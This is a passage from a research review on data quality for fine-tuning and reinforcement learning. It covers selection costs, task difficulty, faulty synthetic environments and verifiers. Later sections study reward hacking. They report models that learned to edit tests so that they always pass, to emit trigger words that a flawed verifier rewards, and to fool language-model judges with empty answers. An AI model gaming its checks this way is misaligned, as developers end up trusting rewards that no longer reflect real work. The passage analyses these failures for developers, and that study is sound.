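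| Pool | AlpaGasus | DEITA | Cherry | Training on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct (about 200,000 examples) | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |
| FLAN (88,000) | $21 | $57 | $188 | $29 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | $13 | $34 | $111 | $16 |
| Dolly (15,000) | $4 | $10 | $32 | $5 |

Selecting data with Cherry cost more than training on the full pool in all four cases, and selecting with DEITA cost more in three. AlpaGasus always cost less. On Evol-Instruct it cost less than a quarter as much as full training, but on the other three pools it saved only a few dollars, and training on the selected subset uses up some of that. Grading Alpaca cost $12.66, and training on the 9,229 selected examples would cost about $2.77 at the same rate per example as full training. The total of $15.43 is 17 cents less than the cost of training on all 52,002 examples.

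Scoring is easier to justify for larger selections. By Ivison and colleagues' formulas, scoring a pool with RDS+ takes a third of the compute needed to train on all of it. For the pool of 5.8 million examples, that equals the compute needed to train on 1.9 million, so scoring makes little sense for a developer who wants only 10,000. Training on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+ matched the result of training on the whole pool, using about 39 percent of the compute, including scoring. Training on a selection of more than a million gave better results than training on the whole pool.

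By the same formulas, scoring with LESS takes 1.5 times as much compute as training on the full dataset. A developer can reduce this by scoring with a smaller model, and can reuse the stored gradients for other target tasks.

Cost is a weaker objection to scoring RL tasks than to scoring instruction-tuning examples. Under Erdil and colleagues' assumptions, each training run costs $480 per task, so having a model read and grade each task first would add little to the total. Having a model attempt each task many times to measure its difficulty would cost much more.

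### Requirements for a fair test

A fair test needs several random draws. For Qwen2 on OpenHermes, ZIP scored 1.7 points more than one random subset and 0.5 points less than another, so a single draw could have shown either a clear gain or a small loss. Liu and colleagues report an MT-Bench score of 4.93 for 6,000 random examples from their noisier pool in one comparison and 4.34 in another. This difference, which may come from the draw, is nearly as large as the gain from their quality score. The scored method needs repeated runs too. Ivison and colleagues averaged three random runs but ran RDS+ only once, so its lead of 1.4 points over balanced random sampling on the Tülu 3 pool is less certain than its lead of 3.4 on the Tülu 2 pool.

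Scored and random subsets should use the same total compute, including the compute used for scoring. If scoring takes as much compute as training on another 50,000 examples, the random subset should have 50,000 more. Even when scoring takes no compute, subsets with the same number of examples can involve different amounts of training. On OpenHermes, choosing the longest examples in each cluster gave Llama 3 about 3 points more than random sampling, but 10,000 long examples contain more text than 10,000 random ones, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

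Finally, the comparison should cover more than one subset size, since Cherry ranked best at 5,000 examples and worst at 10,000. It should also include the whole pool, which beat every 10,000-example subset in three of the four comparisons by Xia, Yu and colleagues.

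## Reinforcement learning on few, many and verified tasks: where the lessons carry over

A score for a fine-tuning example is a guess about what the model will learn from it, which may be why few scoring methods beat random selection. In RL, a developer can measure how often the model succeeds at a task, which shows more directly whether the model can learn from it. Non-redundancy and correctness matter in RL too, though correctness also includes whether the task can be completed. In this section, "quality" means whichever of these properties an experiment varied.

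### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A model trained with GRPO needs both successes and failures on a task to learn from it. If it solves the task with probability p and makes n independent attempts, the chance of getting both is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the model solves the task | Mixed results, groups of 8 | Mixed results, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
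| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

Larger groups make rare successes easier to find, but every attempt uses more compute. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to solve a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that the model has never solved, because they may become solvable later, and discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent. Nearly all groups still contain both successes and failures at that rate, so the reason for discarding the task is presumably that the model has little left to gain from it.

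Useless tasks are expensive to run. If a quarter of a developer's 5,000 tasks never gave a mixed result, running those tasks would cost $600,000 per training run, at Erdil and colleagues' figure of $480 per task.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the difficulty of tasks as the model improves. Each of its 400 environments has one program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. In the sorting environment, a higher difficulty means a longer list of numbers. Training starts with the easiest problems. Whenever the model gets at least 90 percent right at the hardest current level, RLVE adds a harder level, and it eventually drops the easiest ones.

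They compared adjusting the difficulty during training with keeping it in a fixed range, using sorting and multiplication problems. With a narrow range of easy problems, the share of problems with mixed results fell to zero and learning stopped. With a very wide range, only a small share of the problems suited the model at any one time. Adjusting the difficulty kept the share of problems with mixed results highest, and the resulting models also did better on other kinds of problems. When they trained models on 256 environments together for 400 steps, the highest difficulty level reached ranged from 0 to 12 depending on the environment, so no single setting would have suited them all.

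### Selecting problems by their training history

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, used the model's own results to shrink a training set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on 8,523 problems and recorded its average reward on each problem in each epoch. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. They then scored each problem as

s = 1 − Σ (r_k − a_k)² / Σ (1 − a_k)²

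where r_k is the average reward on that problem in epoch k, a_k is the average over all problems, and the sums run over the epochs. Suppose the overall average rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.6. A problem with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 scores 0.98. A problem that the model always solves scores 0, and one that it always gets wrong scores about −2.2. Li, Zou and Liu kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6 and trained the original model again on those alone.

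| Training problems | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 52.4% | 52.5% | 40.5% |
| 1,389 at random | 25.8% | 66.0% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,389 selected | 32.5% | 78.0% | 63.8% | 58.1% |
| All 8,523 | 32.5% | 76.6% | 61.9% | 57.0% |

Training on the selected problems worked about as well as training on the full set. The 1.1-point lead comes from seven more correct answers on MATH500 and three more out of 160 on AMC. The lead over the random subset is 8.7 points, far larger than most leads in instruction tuning, although the comparison includes only one random subset.

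The method saves no compute for the first model, because the developer has to train on all 8,523 problems to calculate the scores. It could save compute if later training runs reused the selection. Like s1K, LIMR supports collecting a large pool of problems and then choosing from it, but it provides little evidence about writing a few problems with great care.

Li, Zou and Liu also fine-tuned the same model on the s1K and LIMO examples. It averaged 38.0 percent with s1K, which is below its score before fine-tuning, and 45.7 percent with LIMO. They conclude that RL makes better use of small data sets when the model is small. Another possible reason for these results is that the model can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, which may be too few for the long solutions in those sets.

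### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) took this much further. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a pool of 1,209 problems and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied between epochs. They then trained the original model on one problem from near the top of the list. In each training step, the model made eight attempts at each of 128 copies of the problem.

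| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| One | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Two | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| All 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

One of the two problems asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the recorded answer is 12.8. The untrained model usually completed the earlier steps correctly, and it answered 12.7 in 58 percent of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6 percent. The model therefore already knew almost all the mathematics in the problem.

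The choice of problem mattered less than one might expect. Almost every problem tested, including some from the middle and bottom of the ranking, raised the MATH500 score by at least 30 points when it was the only training problem. The exceptions were two problems on which the model rarely earned a reward, as the formula for mixed groups predicts.

The main objection is that this training brings out ability the model already had, much as a thousand fine-tuning examples can. Wang, Yang and colleagues largely agree, and present their result as support for the view that base models can already reason well. They also found that much of the improvement may come from fixing the format of the model's answers, both with some of the single problems and with the full set. When they removed the reward and trained the model only to produce more varied output, its MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points, almost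 three quarters of the gain from training on one problem.

A single problem can also provide a lot of training. With 1,024 attempts per step, the model wrote more than a million solutions to the sail problem before it began to overfit. Its solutions to that problem then became long multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

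Accuracy on the training problem approached 100 percent within the first 100 steps, but test scores kept rising long afterward. Occasional failures may explain some of the later improvement. If the model succeeds on 99 percent of attempts, roughly 10 of the 128 groups in each step, or about 8 percent, still contain a failure.

These results are good evidence that most of the 1,209 problems added little once the model had trained on one of them, but weak evidence about tasks that require abilities the model lacks. LIMR has the same limitation, since it also started from a model specialized in mathematics.

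### More problems or more kinds of problem

The *RLVE* experiments separate the number of problems from their variety. Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same training setup each time. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training. Scores rose with the number of environments for all four models. Because a single environment can generate unlimited problems, the models trained on small collections lacked only variety.

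This is similar to the finding on duplicates in meaning. A check for identical text would not flag two sorting problems with different numbers, but they exercise the same skill. In Kazdan and colleagues' formula, generating more problems from an existing environment adds documents, while building a new environment adds new meanings.

The same people designed the training and test environments, which may share a style, so Zeng and colleagues also tested on outside benchmarks. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving. Further training on all 400 environments raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 processor-hours, while further training on the original problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 processor-hours. Some of that difference may come from the environments' adjustable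 difficulty rather than their variety.

*RLVE* used 400 environments, all designed by hand, so it does not support careless bulk production. When its researchers tried having language models design environments, they got ambiguous instructions, unreliable problem generators, and verifiers that could not handle the variety of answers. The careful work on each verifier benefits every problem its environment generates. By contrast, someone who audits 500 separately written office tasks may have to examine 500 verifiers.

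*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a system that instead used GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments imitating applications such as shops and travel services. Each has a database, about 35 tools and ten tasks. The paper's cost figures work out to less than ten cents per task, compared with the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted.

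Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 10 of these environments made it much worse on outside benchmarks. Training it on 100 gave large gains, and training it on 526 gave further gains. More environments also meant more tasks, so this experiment, unlike *RLVE*, cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. It still suggests that a very narrow set can do harm, which matters to anyone buying a few carefully made environments.

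### Tasks that no model could complete

A generated website can look convincing even if its checkout button does nothing. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 websites in six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare, with 6,842 tasks. A program then searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task, and found one for only 48.6 percent of the tasks.

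They sorted the faults into four types:

- **Structural:** a link leads to a page that does not exist.
- **Semantic:** a price field contains "TBD".
- **Consistency:** a product costs $49 on one page and $59 on another.
- **Feasibility:** a form has no submit button, or the condition for success can never be met.

Simple rules that check links and data formats raised the share of tasks that were possible to complete to only 53.2 percent, and a single check by GPT-4 raised it to 70.4 percent. The full method combines rules with four specialized GPT-4 checkers, repairs the faults they find, and repeats the process. It raised the share to 94.8 percent and took 18 minutes per website on average.

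Zhang, Cheng and colleagues then trained a small program to operate websites. It has fewer than 10 million parameters and is not a language model. The table gives its success rates on three outside tests.

| Training websites | WebArena (selected tasks) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, reward for completing the task | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
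| Repaired, with extra reward for progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Repair clearly helped on WebShop and MiniWoB++. On WebArena, the 2.3-point gain from repair without the progress reward is within the margin of error.

The repaired websites also offered almost twice as many tasks that could be completed. A developer could get a similar number by generating about twice as many websites and leaving the faults in, although running the impossible tasks would take extra compute. The experiment doesn't compare the two approaches, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from misleading lessons rather than wasted attempts.

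In a separate test, researchers put individual faults back into repaired websites. Semantic faults were the most common in the original websites but usually did little harm. Feasibility faults were rarer but reduced success the most. An auditor who treats all faults as equally important could therefore spend most of the budget on faults that do little harm.

Agent World Model shows that a model can still learn from faulty environments. GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74 percent of the 100 environments it examined and judged that bugs blocked 14 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that 11.5 percent were blocked. Training in the paper's environments still raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of tool use, and from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks.

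The models never solved 24 to 28 percent of the tasks during training, depending on model size. Wang, Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but if the estimates of blocked tasks apply to the training set, about 40 to 60 percent of those unsolved tasks may have been impossible.

### The same tasks with three verifiers

Wang, Xu and colleagues also compared three ways of scoring attempts in their environments. In the first, a language model reads a record of the attempt and judges it. In the second, a program checks the final answer and compares the database before and after the attempt. In the third, the language model gets both the record and the program's findings. The table compares models of three sizes, in billions of parameters.

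| Verifier | BFCLv3, 4B | BFCLv3, 8B | BFCLv3, 14B | τ²-bench, 4B | τ²-bench, 8B | τ²-bench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 15.8 | 26.4 | 36.7 |
| Language model only | 51.9 | 55.5 | 65.4 | 15.7 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| Program only | 55.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Both | 64.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 | 22.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 |

The combined verifier did best in every column. With either of the other verifiers, the largest model scored 6 or 7 points lower on τ²-bench after training than before, so the choice of verifier alone determined whether training on these environments helped or hurt.

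The paper describes the program as an improvement on the language model, but at 14 billion parameters the program did slightly worse on both tests. A program can reject correct work when the environment fails, for example when a request times out. A language model without the program's findings has to judge from the record of the attempt, which may not show whether the database changed correctly. Unlike the program alone, the combined verifier also gave a small reward for partly completed tasks, so combining the two kinds of evidence may not explain the whole gain.

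To test reliability, Wang, Xu and colleagues had language models judge 100 attempts five times each with the combined method. GPT-5.1 was consistent about 91 percent of the time. A model can repeat the same wrong judgment, so this figure doesn't show how often the judgments were correct.

The combined method costs about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts, or less than a fifth of a cent per attempt. Improving the verifier may therefore be a better investment than buying more tasks, at least when a program can supply useful evidence about the result.

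A carefully made task can still have a poor verifier. WebArena, τ²-bench and SWE-bench, all widely used benchmarks, needed revisions because some attempts were graded incorrectly. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix such problems in SWE-bench, but Zhu and colleagues still found incorrect patches that passed its tests.

### The views of builders and buyers

People who build and buy environments mostly say that quality matters more than quantity, but many have money at stake. The founders Barber and Denain interviewed said their main bottleneck was maintaining quality at scale. One said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher at a smaller AI developer worried about contractors using language models to do the work. Founders have a reason to stress that quality is scarce, because scarcity supports higher prices.

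Buyers have less reason to exaggerate it. One researcher at an AI developer complained of "a large amount of useless bad environments", which people make by having a language model produce a buggy copy of a website. Prices for copies of websites vary widely. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $20,000 each from the research firm SemiAnalysis, while one of their interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack.

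Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), who sell training environments, make the strongest argument for expert work. In *Sweatshop data is over*, they argue that models have mastered the basics and now need environments that full-time specialists build over months. Their example is an infrastructure engineer, who has to keep systems secure and reliable as well as make them run. The essay includes no measurements.

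Agent World Model's cheap environments clearly improved the models, so useful training does not always require specialists. However, the 8-billion-parameter model's gains on BFCLv3 shrank from 26.7 points on simple tasks to 15.3 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. This is consistent with the claim that cheap environments teach the basics and do little for difficult work, although the model's size may also have limited the gains.

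Auriel W, who worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, writes from the buyer's perspective in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. Auriel W claims that broken environments make models worse instead of merely adding noise. In one example, a sales agent acts sensibly on outdated information from a customer database, is penalized for it, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Auriel W gives no data but suggests, as a rule of thumb, that developers fix an environment before training further if it causes more than 5 percent of attempts to fail. Agent World Model, with environment errors in about 4 percent of attempts, was just acceptable by that standard.

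### Defects that only waste compute

A task that the model always solves wastes compute but doesn't teach the model anything false. Some teams, including Zeng and colleagues, discard groups of attempts that all receive the same reward and run more tasks until the batch is full. This keeps those groups out of the update, but generating them still takes compute.

The effect of an impossible task depends on the training method. With GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward, every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing and the task only wastes compute. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used a different method, which slightly penalizes each action and rewards progress. A model trained this way can learn from an impossible task, and they believe their model learned false lessons from such tasks.

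Redundant tasks in a varied collection mostly waste compute, but if the whole collection is redundant, as with the 10 environments from Agent World Model, the model may become too specialized.

A verifier that rejects every correct attempt at a task has the same effect as an impossible task. If it accepts only some correct attempts, training makes the others less likely, so a model could learn to always write "1,200" instead of "1200". Outdated information can do more damage, because it penalizes the behavior the developer wants. If a verifier rewards wrong attempts, the model can learn to seek out the flaw, which is worse than wasting compute.

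One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a success rate of zero is suspect unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. The tasks that no model has solved are a good place to start for a developer who can't audit every task. Each one costs as much to run as a useful task, and some may become useful after a simple repair. Starting there will not find verifiers that reward wrong attempts, because their tasks appear solved.

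## Copying a flaw versus being rewarded for it

A verifier that rewards wrong attempts does damage that has no close equivalent in text data. A model that imitates a corpus with a few errors repeats them about as often as they occur there, whereas a model trained by RL can learn to trigger a verifier's error on almost every attempt, even if it rarely did so at first. "Quality" here means correctness, especially the absence of exploitable flaws, which are false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

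### Two gradients

Imitation and RL use the same basic step, an adjustment to the model's parameters that makes a given response more probable. If g(y) is the adjustment for response y (the gradient of the logarithm of its probability), the two methods move the parameters in these directions:

- **Imitation:** the average of g(y) over the responses in a fixed data set
- **RL:** the average of (r(y) − r̄) × g(y) over the responses that the model itself writes

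Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and r̄ is the model's average reward.

The consequences are easiest to see in a simplified model that has a separate score for each possible response and converts the scores into probabilities. An imitation step changes a response's score in proportion to

q − p

where q is the response's share of the data set and p is its current probability. An RL step changes the score in proportion to

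p × (r − r̄)

Suppose 0.1 percent of the answers in a data set contain a certain error, and nothing in the prompts shows which ones. If the model makes the error 1 percent of the time, q − p is negative and imitation makes the error rarer. If the model makes it less than 0.1 percent of the time, imitation makes it more common. Either way, the error rate settles at 0.1 percent. But if the error always follows a recognizable kind of prompt, the model can learn to make it every time it sees such a prompt.

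When a response earns more reward than average, RL makes the model write it more often, so the next step reinforces it further. This continues until the response earns no more than the average, which may happen only when nearly every attempt uses it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar rule for GRPO and compare it to natural selection. They also point out that a response with zero probability can never spread, because the model never writes it.

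An exploit can spread even if it is rare. If a model makes 64 attempts at each of 5,000 tasks and tries an exploit 0.1 percent of the time, it will try the exploit about 320 times in one pass. GRPO also gives rare successes a lot of weight, because a lone success is far above its group's average. A model can therefore learn a rare exploit as easily as a rare correct solution, since both earn a reward of 1.

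### A worked example

Developers often limit RL with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. The trainer then maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, so β is the price of each nat. The best possible result is

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

A hypothetical model can either exploit the verifier, which always earns a reward of 1, or make an honest attempt, which earns the same reward 30 percent of the time and 0 otherwise. Before training, it chooses the exploit 0.1 percent of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, 0.7 less than the exploit, so training multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(0.7/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 1,100, and the trained model chooses the exploit slightly more than half the time.

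| β | Exploit's share of attempts | Average reward | Tasks really solved | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.30 | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.67 | 14% | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.02% | 6.9 |

A developer who watched only the reward at β = 0.05 would see it rise to almost 1 while the model stopped doing the work.

The example assumes that honest attempts keep succeeding 30 percent of the time. If the model could instead learn to make only the honest attempts that succeed, honest attempts would earn as much reward as the exploit. The exploit's share of attempts would then never exceed 0.33 percent, its share of rewarded attempts before training. Real training falls somewhere between these cases, since the model may get better at the task before the exploit spreads.

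Training does not make an exploit more common unless its average reward is higher than that of honest work. If an exploit works on only a fifth of the tasks and the model cannot tell which, the exploit gets an average reward of 0.2, less than the 0.3 from honest work, and training makes it rarer. If the model can tell which tasks have the flaw, it can exploit those and work honestly on the rest.

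### The same cheating, copied and then rewarded

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of training on the same flaw. The model has to combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, making the test always pass, or changing the target to something easier. The researchers could still check every answer against the original problem.

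The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating. After SFT on this set, models almost never cheated. During the RL that followed, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 percent of attempts. Neither model learned to cheat when trained by RL without SFT first.

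The result did not hold for every model. Khalifa and colleagues gave the same SFT data to six models that had not cheated under RL alone, and four of them still cheated little or not at all. Two models outside that group learned to cheat without any examples.

Another experiment fixed the SFT set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time whether that share was 5, 10 or 20 percent, and a higher share only made the cheating start sooner. This is consistent with the examples setting the initial probability of cheating and the reward determining the final rate. In two Qwen models, however, the 5 percent set also led to less cheating at the end.

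The habit also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues counted how many of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for example by copying the expected outputs into the code. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3 percent before any of this training to 38 percent after RL. A flawed environment can therefore affect a model's work on tasks whose verifiers were not used in training.

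### Filtering, measured in nats

Data selection also pushes towards high scores, but by a limited amount. If a filter keeps a fraction f of a pool, each kept document becomes 1/f times as common, and the KL divergence between the filtered data and the pool is ln(1/f) nats. Keeping the top tenth of the RefinedWeb text, as in the test of the DCLM classifier, gives a divergence of 2.3 nats. Selecting s1K from its pool gives 4.1 nats, and keeping the top 1 percent of any pool gives 4.6.

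These amounts are substantial, since 2.9 nats was enough for the exploit in the worked example to take over half the attempts. But the filter acts only once, on documents that already exist. A flaw that raises a document's score can become at most 1/f times as common, so a flaw in 0.1 percent of the pool can reach 10 percent of the filtered data if the filter keeps the top 1 percent. That increase is serious and fits Leo Gao's warning about strict filters, but the flaw cannot spread further unless someone filters again.

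A developer who filters a model's own attempts and retrains it on the ones that pass gets closer to RL with each cycle. If the reward is 1 or 0, imitating only the rewarded attempts moves the parameters in the direction of the average of r(y) × g(y). This is the RL formula without r̄. Leaving out r̄ doesn't change the average, because g(y) averages to zero over the model's own responses.

In the worked example, each cycle of retraining on the rewarded attempts multiplies the exploit's odds by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The exploit's share rises from 0.1 percent to 0.33 percent after one cycle, 58 percent after six and 99.4 percent after ten, again assuming that honest success stays at 30 percent. Using an environment once to collect SFT examples is therefore much safer than using it for repeated training.

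### Overoptimizing a reward model

Early work on RL for language models mostly relied on reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer optimizes too hard against a reward model. Human comparisons are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimized models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies.

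As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. They optimized in two ways: by RL, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

RL: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Best-of-n sampling produces a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

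Larger proxy reward models led to better scores from the gold reward model, and so did training on more comparisons, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. The same caution applies to comparing a filter with an RL run.

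The gold score must have fallen because of something other than simple random error, perhaps a feature of bad answers that the proxy consistently overrates. Suppose the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, with the true score and the noise normally distributed and equally spread. Half of any gain in the proxy score would then be real, so the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall.

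The experiment used models that are now old, and no human judged the results, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth optimizing against a reward model that learned from M comparisons. They found that the true improvement grows roughly as

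√(min(ln M, K))

where K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, more optimization brings no further improvement and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons therefore extend the useful range by only about 2.3 nats. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well. However, the theory behind it assumes that the comparisons contain no errors or only random ones, so the safe range could be smaller for a verifier with a consistent flaw.

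### Planted flaws in a pass-or-fail verifier

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted consistent flaws in an otherwise perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps of 256 attempts each. In separate runs, the verifier also accepted answers within 10 percent of the correct one, any response containing "Certainly", or any response containing "python". The table shows how often the models solved new problems in one attempt.

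| What the verifier rewarded | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct answers only | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct answers and near misses | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Correct answers and "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Correct answers and "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When "Certainly" triggered the reward, the models learned to open with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. A response can therefore exploit the reward and still solve the problem, which the worked example does not account for. But once nearly every response earned the reward, there were almost no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising.

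With "python", the models learned to write something that looked like program code and then make up its output. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The reward had taught the models a whole way of responding that went with the word, and because it gave wrong answers, they ended up far worse than before training.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take all the responses that contain a trigger and average the advantage that a perfect verifier would have given them. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then trained a separate OLMo model for each of about 60 three-word triggers, including these four:

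| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Triggers that appeared with good answers became more common and left accuracy at a plateau. "Reason step by" was common and appeared with bad answers, and the model learned to keep repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" also appeared with bad answers, but it was rarer, and it faded as the model learned to solve the problems without it.

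In the worked example, a rare exploit that is always rewarded will spread while honest success stays at 30 percent. In this experiment, honest success rose to about 90 percent, leaving the trigger with little advantage. The triggers all started between 5 and 15 percent, so the result is weak evidence about an exploit that starts at 0.1 percent.

The verifier's error rate before training poorly predicted how much it would harm the model. A verifier that accepts near misses only above or only below the correct answer initially produces fewer false positives than one that accepts them on both sides. Yet training with the one-sided verifier gave worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

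The damage depended heavily on how often the exploit worked. When the "python" trigger worked 80 percent of the time instead of always, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. When it worked half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, attributes this to the trigger's low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage, as defined, doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. More likely, honest work soon earned reward more than half the time, so the exploit was no longer worth using.

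Flaws that rejected correct answers were much less harmful, as were random errors. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, so the flaw only delayed training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python" during training, so the flaw involving that word did it no harm. The main results held for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, other training algorithms and repeated runs, but they all come from one arithmetic task with artificial flaws.

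### Judges that accepted empty answers

Models also learn to exploit flaws that nobody planted. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 30,000 questions and used the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge each response against a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94 percent of the trained model's responses were the same short lead-in to reasoning, with nothing after it. The judge still marked about 90 percent of the responses correct.

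*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports a similar collapse with another judge in five of ten training runs on competition mathematics. The runs differed only in their random starting points, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

Verifiers that are ordinary programs can have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the model is supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tests only whether the answer gives the right labels for the listed examples. Models trained by RL learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. But the evidence on exploitable flaws is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

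### KL penalties

A strong enough KL penalty makes RL more like imitation, in that a rare flaw stays rare. At β = 0.3, the exploit in the worked example would end up in about 1 percent of attempts. But the penalty also holds back rare correct behavior. If a model initially uses the only working method in 1 percent of attempts, training raises this to only 22 percent at β = 0.3, compared with almost 100 percent at β = 0.05. To teach a model something new, a developer has to let its behavior change a lot, which also allows exploits to become common.

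Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Zhao and colleagues used a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and their model collapsed anyway. This is not surprising, because in the worked example with β = 0.01, the exploit takes over even if its starting probability is one in a billion. The two coefficients are not exactly comparable, though, because Zhao and colleagues' method rescales rewards.

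### Better verifiers

A verifier can stop an exploit from spreading without catching it every time, as long as the exploit earns less reward on average than honest attempts do. If honest attempts succeed 30 percent of the time, the verifier has to catch more than 70 percent of exploit attempts. If they succeed 2 percent of the time, it has to catch more than 98 percent. Some developers want tasks that a model solves this rarely, so the tasks most useful for training also need the strictest verifiers.

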